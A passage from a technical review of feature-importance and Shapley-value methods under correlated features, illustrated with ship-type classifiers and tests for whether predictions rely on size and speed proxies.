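Length, width, perimeter, area and the ratio of width to length can each be computed from the others, so removing any one of them loses no information. If a table has all five columns, drop-and-refit will rank each of them near the bottom, even for a model that relies almost entirely on hull dimensions. The scores may not be exactly zero, because a tree splits on one column at a time and needs several splits to approximate a missing ratio.

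Impurity importance divides the credit instead, as it did among Nielsen's five speed columns. Each split uses a single column, and when several columns would produce nearly the same groups, chance variation in the training sample determines which one is chosen. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) shows the extreme case, for models that add up a separate curve for each column. When two columns were perfectly correlated, each got half of the pair's importance, and the pair's total was the same as when they were unrelated. If hull size had a total importance of 0.30 split equally among five columns, each would score 0.06 and rank below a single speed column with 0.10.

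In a random forest, the group's total score can change too. Most forests consider only a random subset of columns at each split, and that subset is more likely to include a hull column when there are five of them than when there is one. Adding redundant columns can therefore lower each column's score while raising the group's total.

The remedy is to score the group as a whole. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) defines grouped permutation importance like this:

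Grouped importance of G = average L(y, f(x with all of group G taken from another ship)) − average L(y, f(x))

Shuffling the hull columns together gives each ship another ship's complete hull measurements, so its area still equals its length times its width. In the two-column example, this gives the score of 7.8 at the bottom of the table. That score can't be calculated from the single-column scores, which add up to 4 for ordinary shuffling and 0.39 for conditional shuffling. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of columns together and then retrain the model. Impurity scores are easier to combine because they are shares of one total, so a reader can add up the scores for the hull columns in a published list.

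Meyer and Kleynhans in effect calculated a grouped drop-and-refit score when they trained their model without any of the dimensions. The analyst still has to decide which features belong in a group. Grouping the bridge position ratio with length and width gives a fair total for the hull, but it hides whether the model identifies tankers by their layout or just by their size.

### Shuffled ships that could not exist

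An ordinary shuffle of the width column can produce a ship 300 metres long and 5 metres wide. The training data contained no such ship, so the model's accuracy on real ships doesn't show how it will classify this one. Shuffling a calculated column is worse because it makes the row's values inconsistent. For example, a ship 100 metres long and 20 metres wide can end up with an area of 9,000 square metres. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes the same problem in astronomy. One column in those classifiers is the logarithm of an image's brightness divided by the product of its width and length, and the distortion from shuffling such columns is "non-negligible".

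Hooker and Mentch worked out what a random forest does with such rows. They generated 200 points in which the outcome depended only on X₁, and X₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The points lay close to a diagonal line, and shuffling X₂ moved many of them into the empty corners on either side. In an empty corner, a tree predicts the average of the training points in the same final group, which could extend from either end of the diagonal depending on where the tree split the data. Shuffling X₂ therefore changed the predictions, which made the irrelevant feature appear important.

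A tree that last split on length would classify a ship 300 metres long and 5 metres wide as a big tanker, while one that last split on width would classify it as a yacht. The forest's vote depends on how many trees happened to split last on each feature, which has no bearing on how well the forest classifies real ships.

A larger test used ten features with known weights, two of them correlated. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three other features with the same weight, and often above a feature with 20% more. Linear models kept the right order because a linear fit continues unchanged into regions without data. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

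The effect also appears in real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important by the standard out-of-bag score but quite unimportant when Hooker and Mentch retrained the model after each shuffle. Length and the ratio of width to length had high permutation ranks in Huang and colleagues' XGBoost model, and those ranks may partly reflect predictions for combinations of dimensions that real ships don't have.

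### Shuffling among similar ships

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among similar ships. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to do this that takes little extra computation because it reuses the cuts the forest has already made. To score width in one tree, the program finds all the tree's cuts on columns correlated with width, such as cuts on length at 90 and 180 metres. These cuts divide the ships into cells. The program shuffles width within each cell, measures the loss of accuracy on the tree's out-of-bag rows, and averages the result over all the trees.

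They also explained the ordinary shuffle's flaw in terms of hypothesis tests. A column's expected score is zero if the column is unrelated to both the outcome and all the other columns. A positive score for width can therefore arise just because width is related to length, which is already known. The conditional shuffle tests whether width is related to ship type once the other columns are known.

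Their simulation had twelve columns, four of them correlated with each other at 0.9. The ordinary shuffle scored these four much too high. With the conditional shuffle, the two strongest correlated columns scored about the same as two unrelated columns with weights of the same size. A correlated column with no effect still scored too high, but by much less than with the ordinary shuffle.

The two pairs' equal scores are odd. In that design, the other three columns predict about 87% of the variance of each correlated column, so a complete conditional shuffle should have cut the correlated pair's scores to roughly 13% of the others'. The cells were probably too coarse to remove all the overlap, and the remaining inflation happened to offset the reduction.

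Zhu and Apley (2025) object to the way conditional scores shrink for correlated columns in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. In a linear model, a column with weight β has an ordinary score of 2β² and a conditional score of 2β²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is its correlation with the other column. As ρ approaches 1, both columns' conditional scores fall toward zero, however heavily the model uses them. If the two-column example had a third, unrelated column with a weight of 0.4, that column would have a conditional score of 0.32 and outrank the original two, whose weights are 1.

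The high scores that ordinary shuffling gives to correlated columns are a fault only for some purposes. The letter *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* calls them "not outright wrong", because there is more than one concept of importance. Zhu and Apley's argument is strongest when the correlation might break in future and expose a proxy as a shortcut. A conditional score discounts the overlap between features that would then disappear. The ordinary score includes that overlap, but it also depends on how the model treats ships with impossible combinations of features.

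An analyst can also choose which columns to hold fixed. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for calculating importance scores, includes a general version called relative feature importance. This method shuffles a column among rows that match on the chosen columns. Choosing no columns gives the ordinary score, and choosing all the others gives the conditional score. An analyst could score top speed among ships of similar length without also matching them on average speed, because matching on average speed would leave top speed very little room to vary.

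### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley propose a score that neither tests the model on impossible ships nor lowers a column's score for being correlated with another. To score length, the program divides the range of lengths into intervals containing equal numbers of ships. For every ship in the interval from 180 to 190 metres, it runs the model with the length set to 180 and then to 190, leaves the other columns unchanged, and records the difference in the prediction. It then joins these differences, from the shortest interval to the longest, into a set of curves that show how the prediction changes with length. The score is the variance of the curves. No ship's length changes by more than a few metres, so the inputs stay close to the model's training data. In the two-column example, each column scores 1 whatever the correlation.

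One test used neural networks trained on 100 small samples in which two closely correlated columns mattered about equally. The two columns' permutation scores differed by 0.139 on average, and in the worst sample they were 0.20 and 0.93. The new scores differed by 0.051 on average, and at worst they were 0.20 and 0.38.

Another test is closer to the vessel studies because it includes a random forest. The data had 10,000 rows and four columns. X₁ and X₂ mattered equally, X₃ mattered less but had a correlation of 0.9 with X₂, and X₄ did nothing. The table gives the square root of each score, scaled so that X₁ is 1:

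| Score for the forest | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the true function | 1 | 1 | about 0.7 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Permutation, training rows | 1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Permutation, out-of-bag rows | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Impurity | 1 | 0.80 | 1.86 | 0.01 |

Nielsen scored the columns in the Bornholm forest by impurity importance, which gave the least important of the three useful columns a much higher score than the other two. The ranking was wrong even though the forest predicted accurately, accounting for about 97% of the variance.

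The first row depends on Zhu and Apley's view of importance, in which correlation should make no difference, so a score they designed on that principle was likely to match it. They left conditional scores out of these tests because they consider them unsuitable. An earlier version of their score overrated columns in forests, whose predictions change in jumps, and the table uses the version they developed to correct this. It takes two or three seconds per column, compared with ten seconds to a minute for 50 repeated shuffles.

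### Restricted permutation

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, favour conditional permutation and try to make it more accurate. Their main method converts each column to a bell-shaped scale by rank and predicts it from all the others. It then shuffles only the prediction errors between rows, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the results to the original units. A long ship therefore gets a new width that is plausible for its length and within the range of widths in the data. The authors prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between columns is a Gaussian copula, which may well not be true of a table that mixes tugs, ferries and tankers.

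They repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-column test with a correlation of 0.9. By their standard, each correlated column should score 0.033, compared with 0.176 for an unrelated column with the same weight. The restricted shuffle came close to these values for a linear model and a neural network, but its results for a random forest varied more.

Borgonovo and colleagues also built two scores from accumulated local effects. One was far from the expected values. The other gave the correlated columns the same importance as the unrelated ones. Borgonovo and colleagues say this misses the effect of the correlation, but Zhu and Apley would consider it correct. The two groups disagree about what a score should measure, so neither group's tests can show that the other's method fails.

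The restricted shuffle made the most difference on a standard dataset of 506 records of house prices around Boston. In a linear regression that included products of columns, shuffling a column on land zoning raised the squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would give an error of 84, so the model was making absurd predictions on the shuffled rows. With the restricted shuffle, the column's score fell to 0.72. A second version of the method, which generates artificial copies of the columns, gave a score of 54.

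Extrapolation affected the random forest's scores much less. A forest's predictions are averages of training values, so they stay within the range of those values. In vessel classifiers, which are mostly forests, extrapolation is more likely to change the ranking of features than to produce an absurdly large score.

None of these methods can give separate scores to columns that are exact functions of one another, so these columns need a group score. Length and width determine the perimeter, so a conditional shuffle of the perimeter changes nothing and its score is zero. Accumulated local effects would change the length by a few metres but leave the area as it was, so the row would still be slightly inconsistent.

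### Deleting correlated columns

A simpler response is to delete correlated columns before training. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) tried this with classifiers that separate attacks from normal connections in two network traffic datasets. They removed every column that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another column, which was 15 of 91 columns in the first dataset and 30 of 77 in the second. They then retrained decision trees and neural networks and listed the most important columns again.

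The lists changed; for example, minimum and maximum packet length were no longer among the top columns for the decision trees on the second collection. Subasi and colleagues conclude that correlation is another source of inconsistent explanations. However, much of the change was inevitable, since a column removed from the table can't be on the list. For the neural network on the first collection, none of the top columns had been strongly correlated with another, so none of them had to be removed.

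Their rule also appears to delete both members of a correlated pair. In the two-column example, deleting both would worsen performance by 3.9, while keeping one would worsen it by 0.0975. They give the new lists but not the reduced models' accuracy, which would have shown whether the deleted columns contained information that the remaining ones lacked.

In the second collection, the lists also changed when the researchers altered only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, so some of the difference after the deletions would probably have appeared anyway. In the first collection, the same two columns stayed on top for decision trees whatever the seed. Subasi and colleagues say that importance lists have no practical value for security experts, but these results support the narrower conclusion that a list is unreliable when many columns could replace one another,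 though it can be stable when a few stand out.

A ship table with several versions of length and width is more like the second collection. Keeping one column from each set of near-duplicates and training with several seeds would show which parts of a ranking are stable.

### Columns with many distinct values

Impurity importance is also biased toward columns that offer more possible splits, even when no columns are correlated. A tree keeps the best split it finds, so a column with more of them to try is more likely to look useful by chance. A column with two categories allows one split, one with four unordered categories allows seven, and one with 20 allows 524,287.

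Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect with 120 rows, a yes-or-no outcome and five columns. One column was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no column was related to the outcome, impurity importance still strongly favoured the continuous column and those with many categories. They then made the two-category column informative, with a 30% chance of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other. Over 1,000 runs, its average impurity score was only slightly higher than when it had been uninformative, which was not enough to identify it as the informative column.

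Permutation importance did much better, ranking the informative column first in 93% of runs with a standard forest. It is free from the bias only on average, though *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* describes it as free from the bias. The scores of columns with many categories varied more from run to run, so a useless column could rank first by chance. When the chances of a "yes" were 45% and 55%, the standard forest ranked the informative column first in only 19% of runs, about as often as picking one of the five at random. Strobl and colleagues raised this to 37% with a forest that chooses columns by a statistical test and draws its samples without replacement.

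Cargo type has only a few codes, while length, area and speed can each have hundreds of distinct values, so the bias puts cargo type at a disadvantage in any impurity ranking, including Nielsen's. The size of this disadvantage at Bornholm is hard to guess. Lucky cuts matter most in small groups with weak signals, and Nielsen had thousands of rows and some very strong columns. Any fractional cargo types in the synthetic rows would also have given the column more places to cut.

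*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduced a corrected impurity score that does not depend on a feature's number of categories and takes almost no longer to calculate than the standard score. Scoring the Bornholm forest this way, without the synthetic rows, would show how much of cargo type's low rank came from having so few codes.

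## Shapley values with correlated features

Impurity, permutation and drop-one scores describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. An inspector who has stopped a ship may instead want to know why the model labelled that ship a tanker. Shapley values explain a single prediction by dividing it among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its players, and SHAP is the best-known software for applying them to models. When features are correlated, the results depend on how the software fills in the features it leaves out. Of the two usual methods, one can give a feature no credit for a prediction while the other gives it some.

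### Dividing up one prediction

Suppose a model gives a ship a tanker score of 0.9, and its average score over all ships is 0.2. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.7 among the columns. The calculation starts with every feature hidden and reveals them one at a time, recording how much each new one changes the expected score. A feature's contribution depends on its place in the order, since width adds little after length. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution over all possible orders:

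φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

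Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only the Shapley formula has together. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Two features that contribute equally to every set of other features get equal values, and a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero. When models are added together, their Shapley values add too, so a random forest's values are the averages of its trees' values.

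Calculating Shapley values exactly is slow because M features form 2^M subsets. For example, the 14 features in Huang and colleagues' ship classifier form 16,384 subsets. Most software therefore samples the subsets or uses a faster method for tree-based models.

### Two ways to fill in a hidden feature

A classifier needs a number in every column, so the software has to put something in the hidden ones. The marginal version draws the hidden values from the whole dataset and ignores the visible ones:

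v(S) = average of f(this ship's values for S, another ship's values for the rest)

The conditional version draws them only from ships that match on the visible features:

v(S) = average of f(x) over ships with the same values for S

For a ship 300 metres long, the marginal version might fill in a width of 5 metres, while the conditional version would use a width found among real 300-metre ships. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that the marginal version therefore has the same extrapolation problem as ordinary shuffling.

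Papers also call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". Even specialists mix them up. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which describes the choice as still controversial, lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the interventional version, although they had argued for the observational one.

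A model with two columns shows how much the choice matters. Length and width are in standard units, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model's output is simply the length, and it ignores the width. For a ship with a length and width of 1, these are the values of v:

| Visible features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 1 | 1 |
| Width | 0 | 0.9 |
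| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, where the width alone is visible. The marginal version draws a length at random, which averages 0. The conditional version draws it from ships of that width, whose average length is 0.9.

There are two possible orders, so each feature's value is the average of two contributions. In the marginal version, length contributes 1 whether it comes first or second, and width contributes 0. In the conditional version, length contributes 1 if it comes first and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.55. Width contributes 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.45, so it gets almost half the credit even though the model never uses it.

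For a long, narrow ship with a length of 1 and a width of −1, the conditional Shapley values are 1.45 for length and −0.45 for width. The model would give any ship of that length the same score, even though the negative value for width makes it look as if the narrow hull lowered it.

### Describing the model

The best argument for the marginal version is that an explanation of a model should describe what the model does with its inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish between a feature of a real object and the number entered into the program. A shipyard can't easily lengthen a hull without also widening it, but anyone can change the length in a table without changing the width. The program's inputs cause its output, and we can measure their effect by setting some inputs and drawing the others from their usual distribution,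 which is what the marginal version does.

The Shapley formula guarantees zero credit for a feature that adds nothing to v. In the conditional version, the width changes v because it helps to predict the length, so it can receive credit even though the classifier doesn't use it.

The original SHAP paper defined its values using conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal expectations, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one, and they wrote partly to stop others from replacing it with the conditional version.

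Their experiments are less persuasive than this argument. They tested both versions on linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The marginal values came closer to this product, but for a linear model the product is the marginal value, so the conditional version could not have done better.

Aas and colleagues instead defined the true values conditionally and compared several ways of estimating them against Kernel SHAP, the standard program, which uses marginal draws. In a test with ten skewed, correlated features, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.18, while the best of their methods had an error of 0.20. This shows that their methods can estimate conditional values well, but not that conditional values are the right ones to use. The underlying problem, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) write in *Interpretable Machine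 Learning*, is that nobody knows what the correct explanation of a prediction looks like.

### Respecting the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the strongest case for conditional Shapley values. They point out that two models can make the same predictions on every real case and still have different marginal Shapley values, because the models' formulas differ on cases that never occur.

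They demonstrated this by training a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000, then training it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The retrained network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, presumably by using other columns that reveal sex. Its marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor with only the marginal values might have concluded that the retrained network no longer treated men and women differently.

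Ship data make this kind of substitution easy. Huang and colleagues' four-feature model had no length column, so length would have a marginal Shapley value of zero even if perimeter and width made the model's predictions follow length exactly.

Another of their tests shows that conditional values measure the information a column provides. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no columns about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of columns and calculated how much accuracy each column added on average. These results agreed with the conditional values for the original forest. This is better evidence than a comparison with the conditional formula itself, because retraining measures that information separately.

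Frye and colleagues also tested a model that detects outliers. Each case had 20 features, and in the outliers the first five contradicted the other fifteen. The model found every outlier, so a good explanation should give those five the highest values. The marginal version didn't do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Its random draws also broke the pattern among the other features, which created new outliers during the calculation. The conditional version made far fewer mistakes, though it had an advantage because the researchers knew the exact distribution to draw from. A program that looks for false ship dimensions would be similar, since it also has to detect numbers that are inconsistent with each other.

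### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is better in general. The marginal version suits someone who has been refused a loan, because they need to know what the bank's model responds to. The conditional version is more useful to a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success, because the biologist cares about the genes rather than any particular model.

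They tested both cases. For the loans, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time, and found that following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was also certain in advance, because the model was a logistic regression, in which a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to the average.

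The gene test is more informative. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes the lasso had discarded. However, marginal values worked about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

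For vessel classifiers, the marginal version is the better choice for the question "does the model read this proxy?" Three versions of the two-column model show why. Each cell gives the values for length and then width, for a ship with both equal to 1:

| What the model uses | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| The average of both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
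| Width only | 0 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

The conditional values barely distinguish the three models, and on real data the differences could easily disappear in estimation error.

The same problem could hide a model's reliance on a proxy. Suppose the table had a column for the ship's true function, but the model used length instead. Conditional Shapley values would still attribute part of the prediction to function, because function is correlated with length, and the model would wrongly appear to be using it.

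Conditional Shapley values are better for measuring what information a column carries. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, but body mass index still received conditional credit because it was correlated with waist size and other columns in the model. Conditional values can therefore help check whether a model can reconstruct a feature it is not supposed to use. For example, a fisheries agency that has removed length from its classifier could check whether the remaining columns still carry the same information.

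Adding the values for correlated columns removes some of the disagreement. Length and width together get 1 in both versions of the main example. Aas and colleagues recommend such group totals but found that they can also differ between versions. They sorted 28 features of bank accounts into 12 groups and explained a model's predictions of mortgage default. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most in the conditional version lowered it most in the marginal version. The total for length and width could differ in the same way, because hull size is also correlated with speed.

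### Causal Shapley values

Neither version accounts for the different ways a correlation of 0.9 between length and width could arise. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) propose a third version, in which v(S) is the expected output after someone intervenes in the real world to set the features in S to their values. Any features affected by the intervention also change, while the rest keep their usual distribution.

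The result depends on where the correlation comes from. For the model that uses only length, their method gives these values:

| Source of the correlation | Length | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause affects both | 1 | 0 |
| Length affects width | 1 | 0 |
| Width affects length | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Each affects the other | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The analyst has to supply at least a partial order of causes and effects, but not a complete causal diagram. For correlated features with no clear order, the analyst must also decide whether a common cause or mutual influence explains the correlation. The software then estimates the distributions from training data. Heskes and colleagues assumed these distributions were bell-shaped.

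Hull dimensions mostly belong in the first row because the ship's function is their common cause, so their causal values would match the marginal ones. Calculated columns are an exception, because a change in length also changes the area. Length would therefore still get causal credit in a model that used only area.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a gradient-boosted model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. The marginal version attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. The causal version, which treated the season as a cause of the weather, gave the two days different explanations, since 13°C is mild for December and cool for October.

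Their most useful idea for finding proxies is to split each Shapley value into a direct part, which comes from putting the feature's own value into the model, and an indirect part, which comes from what that value implies about hidden features. An analyst can split conditional Shapley values the same way. In the main example, width's 0.45 is entirely indirect and length's 0.55 is entirely direct. A column with a large indirect part and no direct part carries information that the model uses but gets from other columns.

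### The effect of the background data

SHAP values also depend on the background data, the cases from which the software draws values for hidden features and calculates the average prediction. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, using an artificial table of two features, each between −1 and 1. The label depended mainly on the product of the two features. They made two datasets, one with unrelated features and one with a correlation of about 0.5 between them, and trained a small neural network on each.

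The SHAP values were smaller for the network trained on correlated data because of the background dataset, not because the network had learned to rely less on the features. When Barr and colleagues explained the same network with the uncorrelated dataset as background, the values were almost the same as those for the first network.

Correlation between two features can change their Shapley values without any change to the model, because it can change the model's average output. For example, if a model multiplies two features and both equal 1, the output is 1. When the features are unrelated, the average output is 0, so each feature gets 0.5. When they are correlated, they are more often positive or negative together, which raises the average output to about 0.16. That leaves 0.84 to divide, so each feature gets 0.42.

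The choice of background is not obvious for the Bornholm forest. Nielsen's training table had equal numbers of trips by each ship type, while the table of real trips was about half cargo ships. The average tanker score would probably differ between the two tables, so the same prediction for the same ship could have two sets of SHAP values. Using ships from another sea as the background would give a third set.

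Barr and colleagues also added two redundant columns, made by combining the original features, and two columns of noise. The SHAP values changed considerably, and adding up the parts did not recover the original values. This time they had to train a new network for the larger table, so some of the change may have come from the model. Even so, an analyst should not assume that the SHAP values for five overlapping hull columns will add up to those from a model with only length and width.

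### A limit on what one SHAP value can show

The marginal version gives zero to a column that the model never uses, so a value clearly different from zero shows that the model uses the column somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the size of the value does not, in general, measure how the prediction would respond to a change in that feature.

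Consider three models whose tanker score depends only on length, and a fleet with equal numbers of ships at 100, 200 and 300 metres:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 100 m | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at 200 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score at 300 m | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| SHAP value of length for a 200 m ship | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Effect of 10 m more length on that ship | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

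Model A's score is the same at every length, model B's rises linearly with length, and model C's is constant from 180 to 220 metres and lower elsewhere. Models A and B have the same SHAP value, but a small change in length changes only B's score. Model C has a large SHAP value, even though a small change in length doesn't change its score. A SHAP value compares the ship's score with the average score, so it depends on the model's scores for ships of very different lengths.

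The theorem says that examples like this always exist under three conditions:

1. The method's values add up to the prediction minus the average and, when the model is a sum of separate curves for each feature, each value depends only on that feature's curve. Marginal SHAP meets both requirements.
2. The feature is continuous around the ship's value, and some of the background data lie outside the small range of changes that the user cares about.
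3. The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user looks at one ship's SHAP value and decides whether the model responds to small changes in length. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, each for the model on which the user's rule does worst. Then:

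specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the SHAP value can guarantee anything better. In shortcut detection, a value near zero therefore does not rule out that the ship's label depends on its exact length, and a high value does not show that a slightly different length would have changed the label.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still do well on the models that people train. It also concerns the SHAP values for a single ship. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a plot of the SHAP values for length over many ships traces the whole length curve, including its slope at 200 metres. The proof covers only the marginal version of SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version.

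Tree models do not strictly meet the third condition because their output changes in steps. The same problem can still occur, since a forest could approximate model B with a step just above 200 metres and another just below.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether the output responded, then tried to predict this from the feature's SHAP value. The predictions were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. None of the models was a forest, so the size of the problem for vessel classifiers is unknown.

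Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real responses without any false alarms. A forest would need fewer runs to check a single column, because its output can change only at the cut-offs in its trees, so one run between each neighbouring pair of cut-offs would find every change. When changing a ship's length, the analyst would also have to update the area, perimeter and ratio in each run.

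## Testing whether predictions follow ship type at fixed size and speed

Importance scores and SHAP values describe how a model uses its columns, but they don't show whether it can distinguish a tanker from a cargo ship of the same length and speed. To test that, an analyst has to look at ships whose size and speed are typical of another type, or compare ships of different types that have the same size and speed.

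### Two models with the same accuracy

Overall accuracy is not enough to show whether a model's predictions follow ship type among ships of the same size. For example, in an invented fleet of 1,000 ships, each ship is either long or short and either a cargo ship or a fishing vessel. Model A uses only length, labelling every long ship as cargo and every short ship as fishing. Model B correctly labels 90% of the ships in each of the four combinations of length and type.

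| Group | Ships | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long cargo ships | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Short fishing vessels | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Short cargo ships | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Long fishing vessels | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both models score 90% overall. The counterexample group contains 100 ships, made up of short cargo ships and long fishing vessels, whose length would suggest the wrong type. On this group, model A scores 0% and model B scores 90%.

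An importance ranking might not distinguish the two models. Model B could ignore length, or it could start from the type that length suggests and switch to the other type whenever a second column shows that the ship is unusual for its length. In the second case, shuffling the length column would cut the accuracy of both models from 90% to 50%, a permutation importance of 0.40. Length would rank first in both models, since the second column would score only about 0.14 in model B.

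Real test sets have far fewer counterexamples. Nielsen's test set has only 12 fishing trips, so if a tenth of them were by unusually long vessels, there would be about one to examine. Cargo ships and tankers are easier to compare because they are close in size and the same test set has 200 cargo ship trips and 67 tanker trips.

### A proxy-only baseline

The easiest test is to train a second classifier on only the suspected proxies, such as length, width and top speed, and run it on the same test ships as the full model. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the full model is no more accurate than this baseline. Only the ships that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly count as evidence. If the null hypothesis is true, each model should classify about half of them correctly.

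In the invented fleet, a baseline trained on length is the same as model A. Model B and the baseline are each right about 90 ships that the other gets wrong, so the test finds no difference in accuracy. Two models can therefore be equally accurate but work differently.

Agreement between the models is more informative, but it needs to be compared with the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated. Model B gives the same label as the baseline for 82% of ships, the same rate expected from two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A better measure is the share of the baseline's errors that the full model repeats, which is 100% for model A and 10% for model B. Meyer and Kleynhans's dimensions-only classifier, which performed nearly as well as their full one, could serve as a baseline for this kind of count.

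A medical study shows how strong a proxy-only baseline can be. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find hip fractures in X-ray images. They measured its AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with a fracture higher than a random image without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.78, while a baseline that used only hospital records, such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89.

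The images also contained much of this information, since a similar model could identify the scanner from them almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that the fracture network used it. A baseline shows that the proxies are enough to reach a given accuracy, but a different test is needed to measure the network's accuracy without them.

### Matched pairs

Matching removes the differences in size and speed between the tankers and cargo ships being tested. The analyst pairs each tanker in the test set with a cargo ship of similar size and speed, perhaps within 5 metres in length, 1 metre in width and half a knot in top speed. The analyst uses each cargo ship at most once and drops ships that have no match. The analyst then runs the model and counts the pairs in which the tanker gets the higher tanker score.

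The null hypothesis is that the tanker and its partner are equally likely to get the higher score. This would be true of a model that used only the matched columns, apart from the effect of small differences left within each pair. In the invented fleet, matching on length gives 50 pairs of long ships and 50 pairs of short ones. Model A labels 50% of these 200 ships correctly, and model B labels 90% correctly.

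Nielsen's 67 tanker trips would allow at most 67 pairs. Rejecting the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level would require the tanker to have the higher score in at least 41 of them. This threshold assumes that every trip is by a different ship, because repeated trips by one tanker are not independent evidence.

Badgeley and colleagues ran this kind of test on their fracture network. They took the 207 test images with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures, matching on more and more variables:

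| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same mix of age and sex | 0.76 |
| Same mix of all five patient traits, including weight and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Same mix of patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network did no better than guessing. Matching only on age and sex, the obvious variables to start with, would have revealed almost no problem. A vessel study that matched on length but not on speed could be misleading in the same way.

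A good model can pass this test. Badgeley and colleagues repeated it on another research group's fracture detector, which scored 0.99 on both random and fully matched images. The data for that detector had fewer variables to match on, so this check was less thorough.

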